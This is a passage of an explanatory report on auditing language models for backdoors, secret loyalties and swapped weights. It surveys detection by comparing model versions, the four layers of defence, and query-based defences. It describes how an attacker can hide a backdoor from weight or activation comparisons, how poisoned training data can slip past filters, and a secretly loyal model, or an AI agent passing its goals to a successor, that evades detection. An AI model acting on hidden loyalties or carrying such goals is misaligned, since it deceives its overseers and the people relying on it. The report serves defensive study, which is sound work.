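Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by comparing its weights, its activations on ordinary text, and its next-token probabilities. They turned each set of differences into a ranked list of words, hoping that a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales would put "whale" near the top. The best weight-based method put a word that pointed to the change among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the experimenters knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would have to recognise it in the list.

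An attacker can defeat either the comparison of weights or the comparison of activations and probabilities on its own. Training the model to match its predecessor on prompts without the trigger removed most of the evidence from activations and probabilities, but the backdoor was still detectable in the weights. To hide the change in the weights, an attacker can reorder the units inside a layer and adjust the connections to match. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones no longer gives a meaningful result. That backdoor was still detectable in activations and probabilities. An auditor should therefore use both comparisons, though an attacker could also combine both methods.

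Testing a detection method on clean models is as important as testing it on backdoored ones, because it reveals false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless control model on prompts that contained the trigger, with normal answers, and one of their methods ranked the trigger as highly as it did for a backdoored model. The method had detected something the model had learned to notice, which need not be malicious. In an early trial in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner caught backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but also marked all five clean models as suspicious.

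Version comparison suits a company that receives a fine-tuned model from a contractor and can download the base model itself. It cannot help if the vendor trained the new version from scratch, and it will miss a backdoor that was already in the old one.

### Secret loyalties and swapped models

Banerjee and Aarne (*AI Integrity*, June 2026) describe a kind of tampering, secret loyalty, that most of these methods do not address. A secretly loyal model would pursue an attacker's interests in many situations and adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. Searching for a trigger phrase would not reveal it, because it would not need one. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence for this but might soon acquire them. They consider ordinary backdoors already feasible, and a model with a consistent political bias the easiest case to detect, because the bias shows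 up in its answers to ordinary questions.

The threat model lists nation-states as the most likely attackers and also covers insiders, terrorist groups and AI agents with goals of their own. Among insiders, engineers can change the training data directly, while executives can override security controls and explain away unusual access. An AI agent that helps to train its successor could pass on its own goals. Criminals are low on the list because stealing weights or demanding ransoms pays better than tampering with a model.

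Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. Semgrep's statement that it knew of no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in a widely used open model therefore seems too strong, although bypassing safeguards is a milder effect than hidden sabotage.

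They propose four layers of defence:

- **Infrastructure security.** Developers restrict who can change weights and data, and require several people to approve each release.
- **Data auditing.** Developers filter the training data and record where it came from.
- **Model auditing.** Testers examine behaviour and weights at every stage of training, as well as at the end.
- **AI control.** Operators assume that the model may be compromised, limit what it can do and monitor it while it works.

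A swapped model is the easiest of these threats to counter. If an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one, comparing the running weights with a signed hash reveals the swap. During training, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare with. Banerjee and Aarne consider other direct changes to weights a lower priority, since deleting weights or adding noise leaves obvious signs. This is too optimistic about small, targeted edits like PoisonGPT's, which a developer would notice only by checking the hash.

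Filtering training data is much harder. Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and about 287,000 poisoned ones are enough to create a backdoor. To get that many past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker would have to publish about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the total. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They consider all four layers underdeveloped and want the US government to run exercises in which security firms try to poison leading models.

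### Operators without access to the weights

A customer of a hosted model cannot scan its weights, run probes or subtract one version's weights from another's, and can only test it from outside. Banerjee and Aarne think such testing is unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties. Testing with realistic material is still worthwhile, because an attacker who targets a particular company may use its name, projects or software as the trigger. A thousand prompts containing the company's real project names are more likely to expose such an attack than a million general questions.

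Some defences work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one that averages the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added, which cancels any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. For a language model, a rough equivalent is to have another program paraphrase each question. This should break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on the topic, and a poor paraphrase could change the question's meaning.

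Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor just by querying the model, if the correct answers follow a known pattern. Suppose the correct answers are given by a function f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. To find f(x), the customer picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is completely random on its own, so planting a trigger in x gives an attacker no advantage. If the model is wrong on 1% of random queries, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process makes it more reliable. The method does not work for questions that lack such a pattern, such as those about drainage standards.

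Customers can also buy models from two developers and use each model to check the other's output, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Disagreements would expose a backdoor in either model, unless both developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

Limiting what the model can do helps whether or not it has a backdoor. The engineering company could require its assistant to quote the clause behind every figure, and have an ordinary program check that the quotation appears in the standard. A backdoored model could still quote the wrong clause, but the program would catch an invented one.
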